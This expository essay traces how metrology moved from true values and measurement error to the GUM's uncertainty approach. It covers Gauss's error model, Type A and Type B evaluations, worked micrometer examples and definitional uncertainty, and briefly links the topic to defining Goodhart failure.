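# True values and measurement uncertainty in metrology, and what they imply for defining Goodhart failure

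## True value and error: the older account of measurement

Metrology is the science of measurement and its applications. For most of its history, metrologists judged a measurement by its error, the difference between the value they obtained and the true value of the quantity. But nobody has independent access to the true value; if they did, they would have little reason to measure. This raises the question of whether anyone can still call a measurement wrong. Since the 1990s, international metrology guides have described results by uncertainty rather than error, but metrologists still dispute whether this approach does without true values or relies on them without mentioning them.

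The same question arises for a proxy, a measure that people optimise in place of what they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a guide once people make it their target. For example, a school that drills its pupils for one examination can raise their marks without teaching them more. Calling this a failure means comparing the marks with what they were supposed to indicate, and if nobody can state what that is, it is unclear what the failure consists of.

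Suppose a laboratory wants to know the mass of a steel weight. That mass is the measurand, the quantity the laboratory intends to measure. The value the laboratory assigns to it, say 100.030 g, is the measured value. A true value is one consistent with the definition of the quantity, and the older account assumed that there is exactly one. These terms follow the third edition of the *International vocabulary of metrology* (VIM, 2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's reference documents. Measurement error, in the older usage, is the measured value minus the true value. If the weight's true mass is 100.000 g, the error is +0.030 g.

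Metrologists traditionally split this error into a random and a systematic part. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current edition of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), reprints the 1993 definitions of the two parts. Both definitions use the mean reading the laboratory would get if it repeated the weighing infinitely many times within a short period, with the same procedure, observer, balance and place. The random error of a reading is the reading minus that mean, and the systematic error is that mean minus the true value. The two add up to the whole error.

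A laboratory can estimate the typical size of its random errors without knowing the true value, because the mean of a few dozen readings is a fair approximation to the mean of infinitely many. Systematic error is defined relative to the true value, so it can't be calculated from the readings alone. Eisenhart (1963), in *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems*, proposed treating measurement as a production process whose product is numbers. Scatter is then a property of the process, and a laboratory can study it as a factory studies the variation in its bolts, but doing so doesn't show whether the readings center on the true value.

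### Gauss, Laplace and the model of errors

The distinction is at least as old as Carl Friedrich Gauss. Bich (2021), in *Measurement uncertainty*, begins the history with the asteroid Ceres, which Giuseppe Piazzi observed from Palermo for some six weeks in early 1801 before it came too close to the Sun. Other astronomers' predictions failed. Gauss, then 24, worked out the six parameters of the orbit, and Ceres turned up where he had predicted. His tool was the method of least squares, which picks the values that make the sum of the squared discrepancies with the observations as small as possible. (Legendre published the method first, in 1805; Gauss claimed to have used it since 1795.)

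In a later treatise, published in parts from 1821, Gauss separated observational errors into two kinds. Those he called irregular or random depend on circumstances with no essential connection to the observation. Those he called constant or regular, which metrologists now call systematic, have a constant effect on all observations of the same class or vary regularly with circumstances that belong to the observation. He also saw that the same defect can produce either kind of error, depending on what is measured. If the scale of an angle-measuring instrument has slightly uneven graduations, an observer who measures one angle repeatedly uses the same defective mark each time, so the error is constant. The same defects behave like random errors when the observer measures many different angles, because the readings fall on many different marks.

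The model behind this work is simple to write down:

x = τ + ε

Here x is the measured value, τ is the unique but unknown true value, and ε is the error. The model treats ε as a draw from a probability distribution whose mean is zero, so that errors in one direction balance errors in the other over the long run. Gauss used it to find how errors carry over into a calculated quantity. If U depends on V and V′, and the root-mean-square errors of V and V′ are m and m′, then the root-mean-square error of U is

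M = √(λ²m² + λ′²m′²)

where λ and λ′ are the rates at which U changes with V and with V′. The formula requires small errors, so that higher powers of them do not matter, and it requires that the errors in V and V′ have nothing to do with each other. As Bich points out, the GUM still contains the same equation.

Suppose the sides of a rectangle measure 20 cm and 10 cm, each with an independent random error of about 0.1 cm. The area is 200 cm², and the formula gives its error as about √(10² × 0.1² + 20² × 0.1²), or 2.2 cm². This is less than the 3 cm² we would get by adding the two contributions of 1 cm² and 2 cm², because independent errors partly cancel. If both sides were instead measured with the same ruler, which reads 0.1 cm too long, the errors would not cancel, and every measurement of the area would be about 3 cm² too large.

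Gauss knew this and explicitly excluded constant errors from his theory. He wrote that the observer should "ferret out all sources of constant error and remove them", or at least examine their origins and sizes so as to correct for them, after which it would be as if they had never occurred. The mathematics covers the errors that remain after this work.

Pierre-Simon Laplace came to least squares from another direction. He took the average absolute size of the error as the thing to minimise, and with his central limit theorem, which concerns sums of many independent contributions, he showed that least squares is the best method when the observations are very numerous. Gauss preferred the average squared error. He admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary and defended it by its convenience. It has the merit of showing exactly where the excluded part went, since the average squared error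 splits in two:

average of (x − τ)² = variance of x + b²

The variance measures the scatter of the readings around their own mean, and b is the constant part of the error, which is the difference between that mean and the true value. Gauss's theory deals with the case where b is zero and scatter and error are therefore the same.

The model was still in use when the first edition of the VIM, or VIM1, appeared in 1984. Grégis (2022), in *On the meaning of uncertainty of measurement*, quotes its definition of the uncertainty of a measurement as an estimate characterising "the range of values within which the true value of a measurand lies". By this definition, a measurement is wrong to the extent that its value differs from the true value, and a statement of uncertainty is wrong if the true value lies outside the stated range. The definition provides no way to find out whether either is wrong.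 In the GUM, JCGM grants that such concepts are "valid as ideals" but objects that they focus on quantities no one can know.

### What repetition cannot show

For random error, that objection is only philosophical, because laboratories can get by in practice. Suppose that single readings of the steel weight scatter with a standard deviation of 20 mg. The standard deviation of the mean of n readings is smaller by a factor of √n, so it falls to 10 mg with four readings and 2 mg with a hundred. The laboratory can see this reduction in its own data.

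But suppose the balance also reads 30 mg too high. Averaging doesn't remove this offset, because it is in every reading, and the data look the same as if the balance were accurate and the weight were 30 mg heavier. A laboratory that estimates uncertainty from scatter alone, allowing two standard deviations either side, will report a range from 99.990 g to 100.070 g after one reading near 100.030 g. This range contains the true value of 100.000 g. After a hundred readings, the laboratory will report a range from 100.026 g to 100.034 g, which is entirely above the true value. By VIM1's definition, the extra readings have made a correct statement of uncertainty incorrect.

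Gauss's remedy was to find the offset and remove it, which is often possible. JCGM gives the example of a voltmeter connected across a high-resistance resistor. The meter draws some current and so disturbs the voltage it measures. Anyone who knows the electrical properties of the meter and resistor can calculate the disturbance and correct for it. But that knowledge comes from other measurements, which are themselves inexact, so the correction is inexact too. Bich observes that Gauss doesn't discuss the remaining doubt about how good a correction is. This seems to be the real gap in the older theory. It treats an offset as either present, in which case the observer must remove it, or gone, and doesn't allow for an offset that has probably been removed, but only approximately.

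Many metrologists would not attach a standard deviation to that doubt because of how they understood probability. If a probability is the relative frequency with which something happens in a long run of trials, then an offset that stays the same in every trial has no probability distribution. As Grégis summarizes the reasoning, where there is no frequency there is no probability. For instance, a procedure may calculate one of its inputs from an infinite series and cut the series short. The omitted terms shift every result by the same unknown amount, and repeating the procedure does not sample that shift. On a strict frequency view, the uncertainty from this source cannot enter the final figure, however large the experimenter suspects it to be.

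Laboratories therefore handled random and systematic errors by separate methods and then had to decide whether and how to combine the results. In the introduction to its 2008 vocabulary, JCGM calls this older practice the "Error Approach" and says that no rule can be derived for combining the two kinds of error into a total. People usually estimated only an upper limit for the size of the total error, and sometimes they called that limit the uncertainty.

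A made-up example shows how this affected comparisons. Three laboratories have identical data, with a standard deviation of 3 µg from scatter, and each judges that any offset is at most 4 µg. The first doubles the standard deviation, adds the offset limit and reports 10 µg. The second takes the square root of the sum of the two squares and reports 5 µg. The third reports 3 µg and discusses the offset in a separate paragraph. None of them has made a mistake, but a customer who reads the three certificates will think that one laboratory is more than three times as good as another. If a rival's result differs from theirs by 8 µg, whether the customer sees a conflict will depend on which rule was used.

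Some of the variation was deliberate. According to JCGM, it was common to report a "safe" uncertainty, one that must never be too small, and evaluators often inflated their figures to ensure this. Inflating the figures helps keep people from trusting a number more than they should, but it also costs money, because users buy better instruments than they need or discard good products. Grégis quotes a sharper complaint made in 1965 by Cohen and DuMond, two physicists who worked on the values of the fundamental constants. They asked for whom such an overestimate was supposed to be safe, and answered that it concealed the facts from the scientists who wanted to use the result. BIPM (1978), a report of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, attributes part of the disagreement to interest: people's opinions about error statements depend on how they mean to use them, and a buyer and a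 seller of the same product would probably take different positions. Presumably the seller would like a small figure and the buyer a cautious one.

### From the 1977 request to the third vocabulary

By then, work on a common rule had begun. In 1977 Ernest Ambler of the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST) wrote to the BIPM about the problem. That year the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in the field, asked the BIPM to take it up with the national laboratories and recommend a solution. According to NIST, the CIPM made the request because there was no international agreement. The BIPM sent a detailed questionnaire to 32 national metrology laboratories, and 21 had answered by early 1979. Almost all of them thought it important to have an internationally accepted procedure, including a way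 to combine the separate components into a single total, but they disagreed on what the procedure should be.

The BIPM then convened experts from 11 national laboratories in October 1980, and they produced Recommendation INC-1 (1980), a text of five short points. Its main change was to classify uncertainties by how they are evaluated, either by statistical methods (category A) or by other means (category B), rather than by whether their source is random or systematic. Each category B component is given a quantity that is treated like a variance, and all components are then combined by the usual rule for variances. Anyone who multiplies the combined uncertainty by a further factor must state that factor. The group also advised against the phrase "systematic uncertainty" as misleading. The English text of the five points contains neither "error" nor "true value".

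The CIPM was cautious at first in approving the proposals. In *Expression des incertitudes expérimentales* (1981), it recognised that they "might form the basis of an eventual agreement" and asked the BIPM to try them out in international comparisons. In 1986 it asked everyone taking part in comparisons under its auspices to state a combined uncertainty as one standard deviation. INC-1 was only an outline, so the CIPM gave the job of writing a full guide to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which it thought could better reflect the needs of industry and commerce. Drafting began at a meeting in Paris on 1 to 3 October 1986, which Collé and Karp (1987) report in *Measurement Uncertainties*. The GUM came out in 1993, with corrected editions in 1995 and 2008.

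The vocabulary's definition of uncertainty changed too. According to Ehrlich's *Overview and Rationale of the 3rd Edition of the International Vocabulary*, ISO published VIM1 in 1984 and VIM2 in 1993, and the JCGM and others published VIM3 in 2008. VIM2 uses the GUM's definition, in which uncertainty characterises the spread of the values that "could reasonably be attributed to the measurand", and no longer refers to a range that contains the true value. Both VIM2 and VIM3 still have an entry for true value. Ehrlich, who chaired the working group responsible for the vocabulary, notes in *Evolution of Philosophy and Description of Measurement (Preliminary Rationale for VM3)* (2008) that metrologists of different schools use the same terms, including "true value", "error" and "uncertainty", for different concepts. He considers a single vocabulary that harmonises all the approaches "difficult,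 if not impossible".

The JCGM has been responsible for both the GUM and the VIM since 1997. Seven international organisations founded it, including the BIPM, ISO and the international unions of pure and applied physics and chemistry. An eighth, for laboratory accreditation, joined in 2005. Working Group 1 maintains the GUM and Working Group 2 maintains the VIM. All eight organisations received drafts of VIM3 for comment in 2004 and 2006, and all eight approved it.

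The GUM and the VIM are guides, not laws. The VIM, published by ISO/IEC as *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007), is meant as a common reference for scientists, governments, trade associations and accreditation bodies. Both documents gain authority when institutions adopt them. In October 1992, before the GUM was published, NIST based its policy for reporting its own measurement results on the CIPM's approach. Accreditation bodies, which certify that laboratories are competent, pass the wording on to those laboratories. For example, *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), from the accreditation body IAS, takes its definition of a coverage interval word for word from the VIM, including the phrase "the set of true quantity values" of a measurand.

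## How the GUM states uncertainty without a true value

A laboratory that adopts the GUM asks which values its evidence does not rule out, rather than how far its measured value lies from the true one. JCGM and VIM2 both define uncertainty as a parameter, attached to the result of a measurement, that characterises "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand". The parameter is usually a standard deviation, in which case it is called the standard uncertainty and written u.

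Uncertainty in the GUM's sense is different from error. A measured value can have a large uncertainty even if it happens to match the measurand almost exactly. Similarly, if someone guesses that a stranger is 40, give or take ten years, the guess is uncertain by ten years even if the stranger turns out to be exactly 40.

JCGM calls the definition "operational" because it focuses on what a laboratory has, the result and its evaluated uncertainty, rather than on a true value. Whether the GUM avoids relying on true values depends partly on how laboratories evaluate that uncertainty.

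### From readings to a single figure

The laboratory first specifies the measurand in as much detail as the required accuracy demands. For the length of a steel bar to the nearest micrometre, it must state the temperature and pressure at which the length applies. To the nearest millimetre, it needn't. It then writes a measurement model, an equation that gives the measurand in terms of other quantities:

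Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

Y is the measurand, and the X's are everything that could contribute significantly to the uncertainty, including instrument readings, corrections and handbook data. If Y is the power a resistor gives off as heat, the X's are the voltage, the resistance at a reference temperature, the actual temperature and the rate at which resistance changes with temperature. Putting the best estimate of each X into the equation gives the measured value, y.

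Each estimate also needs a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated readings. If n independent readings q₁, …, qₙ have the mean q̄, then

s² = Σ(qₖ − q̄)² / (n − 1)  and  u(q̄) = s/√n

In JCGM's illustration, twenty temperature readings have a mean of 100.14 °C and a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the standard uncertainty of the mean is 0.33 °C.

A Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as earlier measurements, calibration certificates, manufacturers' specifications or experience with the instrument. The laboratory expresses this information as a probability distribution and takes its standard deviation as the standard uncertainty. If a certificate gives the uncertainty of a mass standard as 240 µg "at the three standard deviation level", the standard uncertainty is 240/3 = 80 µg. Sometimes the laboratory knows only that a quantity lies within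 ±a of some value and has no reason to favour any part of that range. It then uses a rectangular distribution, which treats every value in the range as equally probable and has a standard deviation of a/√3. If values near the middle are more plausible, a triangular distribution, with a standard deviation of a/√6, may be more realistic.

The GUM does not rank Type A evaluations above Type B, although people tend to regard the first as data and the second as guesses. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings is uncertain by about 24 percent, and one calculated from fifty readings by 10 percent. A technician who has used an instrument for years may well know its faults more precisely than that. Type A evaluations also need judgment, because someone has to decide whether the readings were independent.

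The laboratory combines these figures with the law of propagation of uncertainty:

u_c²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here u_c is the combined standard uncertainty, each c is the rate at which y changes with one input, and r is the correlation coefficient of two estimates, which ranges from −1 to +1. The second sum covers every pair of different inputs. When every r is zero, only the first sum remains, which is Gauss's formula, with the same restriction to small errors.

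The second sum is the covariance term, which accounts for inputs that share a source of uncertainty. In JCGM's example, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000 Ω resistors against the same standard resistor, whose standard uncertainty is 0.1 Ω, and then connects them in series. If the standard is slightly off, all ten calibrations are off in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is ten times 0.1 Ω, or 1 Ω. Leaving out the covariance term would give 0.32 Ω. Bich warns against the loose phrase "correlated quantities", because the resistances are fixed and the correlation is between the random variables that describe what the laboratory knows about them.

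Some users want a range rather than a standard deviation, especially in commerce or where safety is at stake. The laboratory multiplies u_c by a coverage factor k, usually between 2 and 3, to get the expanded uncertainty U. If the distribution is roughly normal and rests on enough data, k = 2 gives a range with a probability of about 95 percent. The multiplication adds no information, and the laboratory must state k so that the next user can recover u_c.

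### Giving a probability to something that doesn't vary

A Type B evaluation can assign a standard deviation to an offset that is the same in every reading. A strict frequency view of probability rules out assigning one.

JCGM instead accepts probability as a degree of belief, which it explains through betting. If you are rational and don't care whether you win a small prize if an event happens or the same prize if it doesn't, your degree of belief in the event is 0.5. You can hold that degree of belief about something already settled, such as whether a coin under a cup has landed heads. Similarly, an unknown offset has one value, and the distribution describes what the laboratory knows about it.

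To show the consequence, JCGM considers readings that need two corrections, an offset α and a scale factor β, so that each corrected value is α + βqₖ. Both corrections stay the same throughout the measurement. The law of propagation gives the variance of the corrected mean as

u² = u²(α) + q̄² u²(β) + β² s²/n

Only the last term, called random in the older vocabulary, gets smaller as the laboratory takes more readings. If all three terms describe incomplete knowledge, the laboratory can justifiably add them.

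This fixes the steel weight example, where a hundred readings gave a range that excluded the true mass. Suppose the laboratory had thought an offset of up to 40 mg was possible in either direction. A rectangular distribution converts that limit into a standard uncertainty of 23 mg. After a hundred readings, the scatter contributes only 2 mg, so the combined standard uncertainty is still 23 mg. With k = 2, the range is 99.984 g to 100.076 g, which contains the true mass of 100.000 g. This also resolves the disagreement among the three laboratories that had a scatter of 3 µg and an offset limit of 4 µg. If they all treat the limit as rectangular, they all report a combined standard uncertainty of 3.8 µg.

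A drawback of the GUM's approach is that laboratories must supply probabilities they may have little basis for. *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, published six years before the GUM, notes that experimenters often have to assess these probabilities "in the absence both of statistical data and the prospect of data". The paper adds that metrologists arguably need an objective theory of errors, since without one they couldn't establish that two fundamental measurements conflict.

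Statisticians also complained that the GUM's combined figure mixes a standard deviation calculated from the frequencies of readings with one that expresses belief, and it isn't obvious what the mixture means. *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications* (de Courtenay and Grégis, 2017) traces the debate that followed. The statistician Leon Gleser wrote in 1998 that neither frequentists nor Bayesians could fully endorse the mixture. (Bayesians treat all probabilities as states of knowledge and revise them as data come in.) JCGM answers that both kinds of distribution are models of what we know, and that the rules for combining variances are the same for both.

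Later supplements to the GUM moved further toward the Bayesian view. *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis* objects that the supplements are "philosophically inconsistent with the GUM" and that the change was made with little input from the metrologists who do uncertainty analysis. Bich, who favours the change, reports that a 2014 attempt to revise the GUM itself failed because GUM users rejected the revision.

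### The thickness of a sheet

JCGM uses a micrometer measurement of a sheet of material to explain where errors come from. A micrometer closes two flat faces on an object and shows the gap between them. With invented figures, the same measurement shows how the whole procedure works. (The example assumes that the sheet is equally thick everywhere, which no real sheet is.)

The laboratory takes ten readings, which have a standard deviation of 2.0 µm. The micrometer's calibration certificate gives a standard uncertainty of 1.0 µm. The zero setting, which is the reading when the faces touch, could be wrong by up to 1 µm either way. The faces also squeeze the sheet slightly. The laboratory corrects for this, but its correction could be wrong by up to 0.5 µm either way. The model is a sum:

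thickness = mean reading + calibration correction + zero correction + compression correction

Every c is therefore 1, and the four estimates are independent.

| Source | What the laboratory knows | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | s = 2.0 µm, ten readings | Type A: 2.0/√10 | 0.63 µm | 22% |
| Calibration | certificate | Type B: as stated | 1.0 µm | 55% |
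| Zero setting | within ±1 µm | Type B: 1/√3 | 0.58 µm | 18% |
| Compression | within ±0.5 µm | Type B: 0.5/√3 | 0.29 µm | 5% |

The combined standard uncertainty is

u_c = √(0.63² + 1.0² + 0.58² + 0.29²) = 1.35 µm

If the corrected mean is 500.0 µm, the laboratory can report a thickness of 500.0 µm with a standard uncertainty of 1.35 µm. With k = 2, the expanded uncertainty is 2.7 µm, and the range is 497.3 µm to 502.7 µm.

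The table also helps the laboratory decide what to improve. Taking a hundred readings instead of ten would reduce the combined uncertainty only to 1.21 µm, while halving the calibration uncertainty would reduce it to 1.03 µm.

Whether a component of uncertainty is Type A or Type B depends on how the laboratory works. If setting the zero is part of the procedure, JCGM advises repeating it before every reading. Variation in the zero then adds to the scatter of the readings, so the Type A figure includes the resulting uncertainty. The laboratory must leave that uncertainty out of the Type B figure to avoid counting it twice.

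Suppose the laboratory measures a second, similar sheet with the same micrometer and the same zero setting to find the difference in thickness. Any mistake in the calibration, zero or compression corrections affects both results equally, so the results are correlated, with a coefficient of 0.78. The covariance term is negative because the laboratory subtracts one thickness from the other, and the uncertainty of the difference is 0.89 µm. Without the covariance term, the laboratory would get 1.91 µm. For the total thickness of the two sheets, the covariance term would be positive and the uncertainty would be 2.54 µm.

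This example also shows that the practical effect of the dispute between Bayesians and frequentists depends on the number of readings. Bich argues that the usual Type A figure is too small when there are few readings, and that laboratories should multiply it by √((n − 1)/(n − 3)). With ten readings, this raises the repeatability component from 0.63 µm to 0.72 µm and the combined uncertainty from 1.35 µm to 1.39 µm, which few customers would notice. With four readings, the combined uncertainty would rise from 1.55 µm to 2.10 µm. With three or fewer, the formula gives no answer, which is one reason metrologists disliked it. Bich replies that laboratories taking so few readings typically rely on the instrument's performance in earlier, much larger tests.

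### Two reasons to avoid the term "true value"

Nobody used the sheet's true thickness to calculate the 1.35 µm, but the laboratory may still need the idea of a true thickness. JCGM gives two arguments for avoiding the term, and they support quite different conclusions.

The first argument is that the word "true" is redundant. A measurand is a particular quantity, such as the thickness of a given sheet at 20 °C, so "the value of the measurand" already means the value of that particular quantity. In the same way, the true number of chairs in a room is just the number of chairs. JCGM explicitly regards "value of a measurand" and "true value of a measurand" as equivalent.

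This is a reasonable argument for dropping the word "true", but it assumes that the measurand has a value, so it gives no reason to stop believing in a true value. Someone who accepts the argument can still think, like Gauss, that the sheet has one thickness and that the laboratory is trying to find it.

The second argument is that true values and errors are unknowable. A laboratory can't learn the exact thickness of the sheet, so it can't learn the exact error of its result. A concept meant for practical use should therefore refer to the value a laboratory attributes to the measurand and the spread of other values it could reasonably have attributed, since laboratories can obtain both. JCGM writes that this "uncouples the often confusing connection between uncertainty and the unknowable quantities".

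The fact that we can't know a true value exactly is a doubtful reason not to refer to it. Nobody knows exactly how many fish live in a large lake, but an estimate of their number still refers to the actual number. Bich makes the point with the mass of the electron. Physicists believe that it has a single value, which they don't know, but they can say with a probability of about 68 percent that it lies within about three parts in ten billion of their best estimate. This is a very informative statement about the unknown mass. Ehrlich, in *Terminological Aspects of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, observes that the GUM only implies, and only in places, that true value and error are of little or no use.

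The two arguments also don't fit together well. If the value of the measurand is the same as the true value, it is equally unknowable, and JCGM agrees that nobody can know it exactly. The second argument then implies that laboratories should avoid referring to it too. But the GUM describes the objective of measurement as determining the value of the measurand, and a result as an estimate of that value.

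### Why both descriptions give 1.35 µm

JCGM compares the two descriptions mathematically and finds that a laboratory will get the same figures from either. The older description is Gauss's model, with w for the estimate and μ for the true value:

w = μ + ε

Subtracting the constant μ from w shifts the distribution without changing its width, so ε has the same standard deviation as w. The correlations are also the same, so the law of propagation gives the same combined uncertainty whether we think of it as the uncertainty of the estimate or as the likely size of its error.

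The laboratory estimates that the sheet is 500.0 µm thick. If the thickness is really 499.0 µm, the error is +1.0 µm, and if it is really 502.0 µm, the error is −2.0 µm. Each possible thickness corresponds to one possible error, so an uncertainty of 1.35 µm about the thickness is also an uncertainty of 1.35 µm about the error.

According to JCGM, this result holds only if probability is a degree of belief, or if every component comes from the statistics of repeated readings. Someone who defines probability as frequency can calculate a standard deviation of 0.63 µm from the readings but has to report the other three components separately. So the improvement over older practice comes from a change in how metrologists understood probability, which they could have made while still talking about true values and errors.

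JCGM concludes from the equivalence that its approach makes any mention of error "entirely unnecessary". That seems right about the arithmetic, but the equivalence works in both directions, so a laboratory that prefers to speak of errors could just as fairly say it does not need to mention attributed values. Experimenters can also follow the procedure without taking a side. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Brillouin Frequency Shift Measurement*, which reports measurements of how a plastic changes the frequency of scattered light, mentions the debate about whether a measurand has a true value and then applies the GUM in the usual way.

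### Is the "value of the measurand" a true value under another name?

Critics object that the GUM has only renamed the true value. *Subjectively- vs. Objectively-Based Uncertainty Evaluation in Metrology and Testing* (Pavese, 2008) points out that JCGM removed the word "true" without putting "measured" in its place. Laboratories can observe only measured values, but under the GUM they correct their results toward the value of the measurand, which nobody can observe. The GUM also assumes that the expected error is zero after this correction. Pavese argues that no experiment could verify this, because it would require comparing the corrected results with the unknown value.

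Other readers treat the two terms as interchangeable without complaint. *Coverage Intervals*, which discusses the ranges that laboratories report under the GUM, describes the number in the middle of such a range as an estimate of the true value of the measurand.

The compression correction shows why the idea of a true value is hard to remove. The micrometer reading correctly records how far apart the two faces were while they pressed on the sheet, but the laboratory corrects the reading because it wants the thickness of the sheet when nothing is pressing on it. If there were no such thickness, there would be nothing to correct. De Courtenay and Grégis therefore suggest reading the older theory's equation not as a description but as an instruction to keep looking for effects that separate readings from what experimenters intend to measure. Experimenters can follow this instruction without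 ever having a true value to compare their result with.

Bich has a more technical objection. The methods laboratories use to calculate a best estimate and its uncertainty come from estimation theory, the branch of statistics concerned with inferring unknown quantities from data. That theory defines a good estimate by its expected distance from the true value. Bich knows of no working alternative built only from operational concepts. One may still be possible, but the GUM's defenders are using mathematics whose usual justification refers to true values.

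JCGM's *2.11 true quantity value*, the entry in VIM3, mentions approaches that go further than the GUM by dropping the concept of true value altogether and judging results by whether they are compatible with one another. It lists these separately from the "Uncertainty Approach", which retains true values in a modified form.

### Bridgman's operationalism

The word "operational" recalls the physicist Percy Bridgman. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), which Bich discusses, Bridgman argued that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His model was Einstein's analysis of simultaneity. Einstein had asked what observers would have to do to establish that two distant events happen at the same time, and found that whether the events are simultaneous depends on how the observers are moving.

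Bridgman applied the same method to length. We measure a table with a rod, but we can't lay rods end to end to a star, so we use other operations for that distance. By Bridgman's principle, the two sets of operations define different concepts, even if we call both length. He also observed that measuring with a rod is much more complicated than it looks, because many effects influence the result.

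Bich thinks metrologists were right to conclude from this that no measurement is completely direct. Even someone who compares an object with a ruler needs a model of the measurement, though the corrections may be too small to matter. But he thinks they were wrong to conclude that a quantity has no true value. Taking that position seriously, he says, would be paralysing in practice, because the experimenter would have nothing to measure.

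He also thinks the bad lesson comes from a misreading of Bridgman, who wrote of a "penumbra of uncertainty" around our concepts and added that we penetrate it by improving the accuracy of measurement. Bich takes this to mean ordinary measurement uncertainty, which better instruments can reduce. Later readers may have taken it to mean a permanent limit that comes from our inability to define a quantity completely. Bich could not find out who first read it that way, so the history is partly conjecture, but he sees traces of that reading in the GUM's Annex E and especially in the vocabulary.

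The GUM is not operationalist in Bridgman's strict sense. A strict operationalist would say that a micrometer and an optical instrument measure two different quantities, each defined by its own procedure. But JCGM advises a laboratory to revise its model if independent determinations "of the same measurand" show that the model is incomplete. That advice makes sense only if different operations can measure the same quantity. The GUM's definition of uncertainty is operational in the weaker sense that laboratories can apply it using only what they know.

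### What the defenders can say in reply

The GUM's defenders, among them Raghu Kacker of NIST, consider this weaker sense sufficient. In *Removing divergence of JCGM documents from the GUM (1993)*, Kacker calls the operational view the GUM's "signal contribution" because it disconnected uncertainty from true value and error. In *Measurement uncertainty and its connection with true value in the GUM* (2018), he describes measurement as assigning a result to describe a measurand. On this view, the laboratory that reports 500.0 µm and 1.35 µm has summarised its knowledge of the sheet. *Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide to the Expression* treats two such numbers as the mean and standard deviation of a probability distribution that represents a state of knowledge. The laboratory doesn't need to know the distribution's full shape.

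The defenders can therefore admit that the sheet has a thickness and still deny that a statement of uncertainty is a claim about how close the result is to it. This changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose the sheet is actually 504 µm thick. By the definition in VIM1, the laboratory's range of 497.3 µm to 502.7 µm would be wrong because it excludes the true value. By the GUM's definition, the range could still correctly state what the evidence supported. It would be wrong if the laboratory had miscalculated, ignored its calibration certificate or left out the covariance where it was needed. Another laboratory could find any of these mistakes by checking the records, without knowing the true thickness.

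This reply answers the charge of renaming better than the redundancy argument does. The laboratory can still be interested in the value of the measurand, but its uncertainty statement is judged by whether it follows from the available evidence. This also means that a laboratory can do everything correctly and still mislead its customer, for instance because of an effect that nobody noticed. De Courtenay and Grégis object to this. In their view, the demand that results be correct has given way to a demand that they express our knowledge rationally, and a customer who wants a sheet that fits a 500 µm slot presumably cares about correctness.

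The operational view has not prevailed in later official documents. *Operational Measurement Uncertainty and Bayesian Probability Distribution* (Kacker, Kessel and Sommer, 2020) criticizes later JCGM documents for undermining the operational concept and returning to the earlier practice of stating a possible error relative to the true value. A 2023 definition describes uncertainty as doubt about the true value, a term the GUM had avoided.

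## Incompletely defined quantities and the set of true values

Anyone who speaks of doubt about "the true value" assumes there is exactly one. The micrometer example relied on this assumption, since it used a sheet of uniform thickness. In an annex to the GUM, JCGM uses a sheet of uneven thickness to explain why it considers a unique true value "only an idealized concept".

Suppose a customer asks for the thickness of a sheet at 20 °C and doesn't say where. The laboratory closes the micrometer near one corner and gets a corrected value of 500 µm. In the middle of the sheet it would have got 506 µm. The customer's description fits both thicknesses equally well, so the laboratory has no grounds for calling one of them the true thickness and the other a mistake. The general argument has four premises:

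1. Any definition of a quantity contains a finite amount of detail.
2. Different quantities in the world can therefore satisfy the same definition, as the thickness at the corner and the thickness in the middle both do.
3. These quantities have different values.
4. A true value is any value consistent with the definition.

If all four hold, the thickness of the sheet has several true values.

Any definition omits some details, but it allows several true values only if those details affect the quantity. Whether they do is a factual question about each quantity. Even if the customer names a place, the description omits the humidity, the barometric pressure and the way the sheet is supported, all of which could conceivably affect the thickness. JCGM concludes that a complete description would take an infinite amount of information. A definition of the number of chairs in a room also omits the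 humidity, but this doesn't produce several values because humidity doesn't affect the number of chairs.

The premise about the meaning of "true value" is easier to dispute. It is the VIM's definition, but someone who sides with Gauss could answer that a true value belongs to a definite quantity and that the customer hasn't specified one. On this view, the sheet has many thicknesses, one for each place, each with a single true value. The GUM's account is similar. According to JCGM, if the laboratory had applied the micrometer to a different part of the sheet, it would have measured a different quantity with a different true value.

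The 2026 draft of the fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* also gives this reading some support, perhaps unintentionally. It interprets a statement such as "the mass of object A = 0.1234 kg" as an equation, meaning that the mass of the object and 0.1234 times the kilogram are the same mass. But if the thickness of the sheet were the same length as both 500 µm and 506 µm, then 500 µm would equal 506 µm. To avoid this, we have to say that "the thickness of the sheet" stands for more than one length. It therefore seems best to understand several true values as the result of an ambiguous description.

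Some definitions have the opposite problem, because nothing satisfies them. JCGM gives the example of the speed of sound in dry air of a stated composition, temperature and pressure. The definition implies infinitely wide flat waves of vanishingly small amplitude, which no laboratory can make. The laboratory measures real waves and corrects the result to predict what it would have found with ideal ones.

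### The 5 µm that no micrometer can remove

JCGM uses the term definitional uncertainty for the part of measurement uncertainty that results from the finite detail in a measurand's definition. (In the GUM, the term is "intrinsic" uncertainty.) A laboratory can estimate it by measuring at many places on the sheet with the same instrument and method. Suppose that single readings at different places have a standard deviation of 5.4 µm. Part of this is the micrometer's own scatter, which was 2.0 µm for repeated readings at one place. Since variances add, the variation in the sheet itself is

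√(5.4² − 2.0²) = 5.0 µm

The earlier calculation gave 1.35 µm as the standard uncertainty of the thickness at one place. If the customer names no place, the total is

√(1.35² + 5.0²) = 5.2 µm

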